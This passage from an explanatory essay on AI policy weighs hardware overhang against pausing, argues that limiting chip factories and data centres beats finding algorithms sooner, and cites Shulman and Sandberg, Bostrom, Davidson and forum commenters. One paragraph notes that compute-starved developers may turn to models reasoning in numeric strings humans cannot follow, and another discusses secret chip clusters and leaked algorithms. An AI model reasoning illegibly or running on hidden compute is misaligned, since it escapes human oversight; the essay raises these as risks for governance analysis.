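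Even during a five-month delay, the world's chip stock would grow by only about half, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about how many copies of the AI it could run. The risk of building an overhang is therefore a reasonable objection to a long pause that doesn't limit chip production, but a poor one to a delay of weeks or months.

### Finding the software sooner or slowing the hardware

Shulman and Sandberg's argument implies that developing the software sooner or slowing hardware progress could avoid a large overhang. Developing the software sooner made more sense when they wrote in 2010, because far fewer chips existed. Finding the algorithm a year earlier would now reduce the number of copies of the AI by a factor of only 2.6, and would leave one less year to prepare.

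Slowing hardware is more promising, and Bostrom's view that faster hardware is bad on balance supports this. Slower hardware would probably also slow progress in language models, if their time horizons grow in step with compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Chips are also easier to control than ideas. Astral Codex Ten notes that only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in countries that the United States or China could influence.

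Instead of *AI 2040*'s approach, Davidson tentatively prefers that governments ban new chip factories and data centres and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If that went badly, they could start building again. A government that began by expanding hardware and changed its mind would have to destroy very expensive data centres, which few would be willing to do. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, another commenter favours a similar policy and thinks that in many cases it could gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

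The policy has drawbacks for safety. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, but those with less may turn to smaller models that reason in strings of numbers no human can follow. New algorithms are also easier to steal than chips. Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that need a huge cluster, or designing software and chips together so that stolen software runs badly on anyone else's hardware.

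Hidden chips would also matter more if the legal stock stayed fixed. A secret cluster with 1.5% of the original chips would keep its size relative to the legal stock, and its owners could use every algorithm that leaked. In AI 2040, the legal stock grows 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, which would make the same cluster negligible by comparison.

Controlling hardware could matter even if language models are not the main danger. A commenter under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thinks language models learn difficult new skills too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion soon, but that their profits are paying for chips that some other discovery could use. If the system built from that discovery needed little compute to train, a limit on training runs might never affect it, but a limit on chip production would still reduce the number of copies its owners could run.
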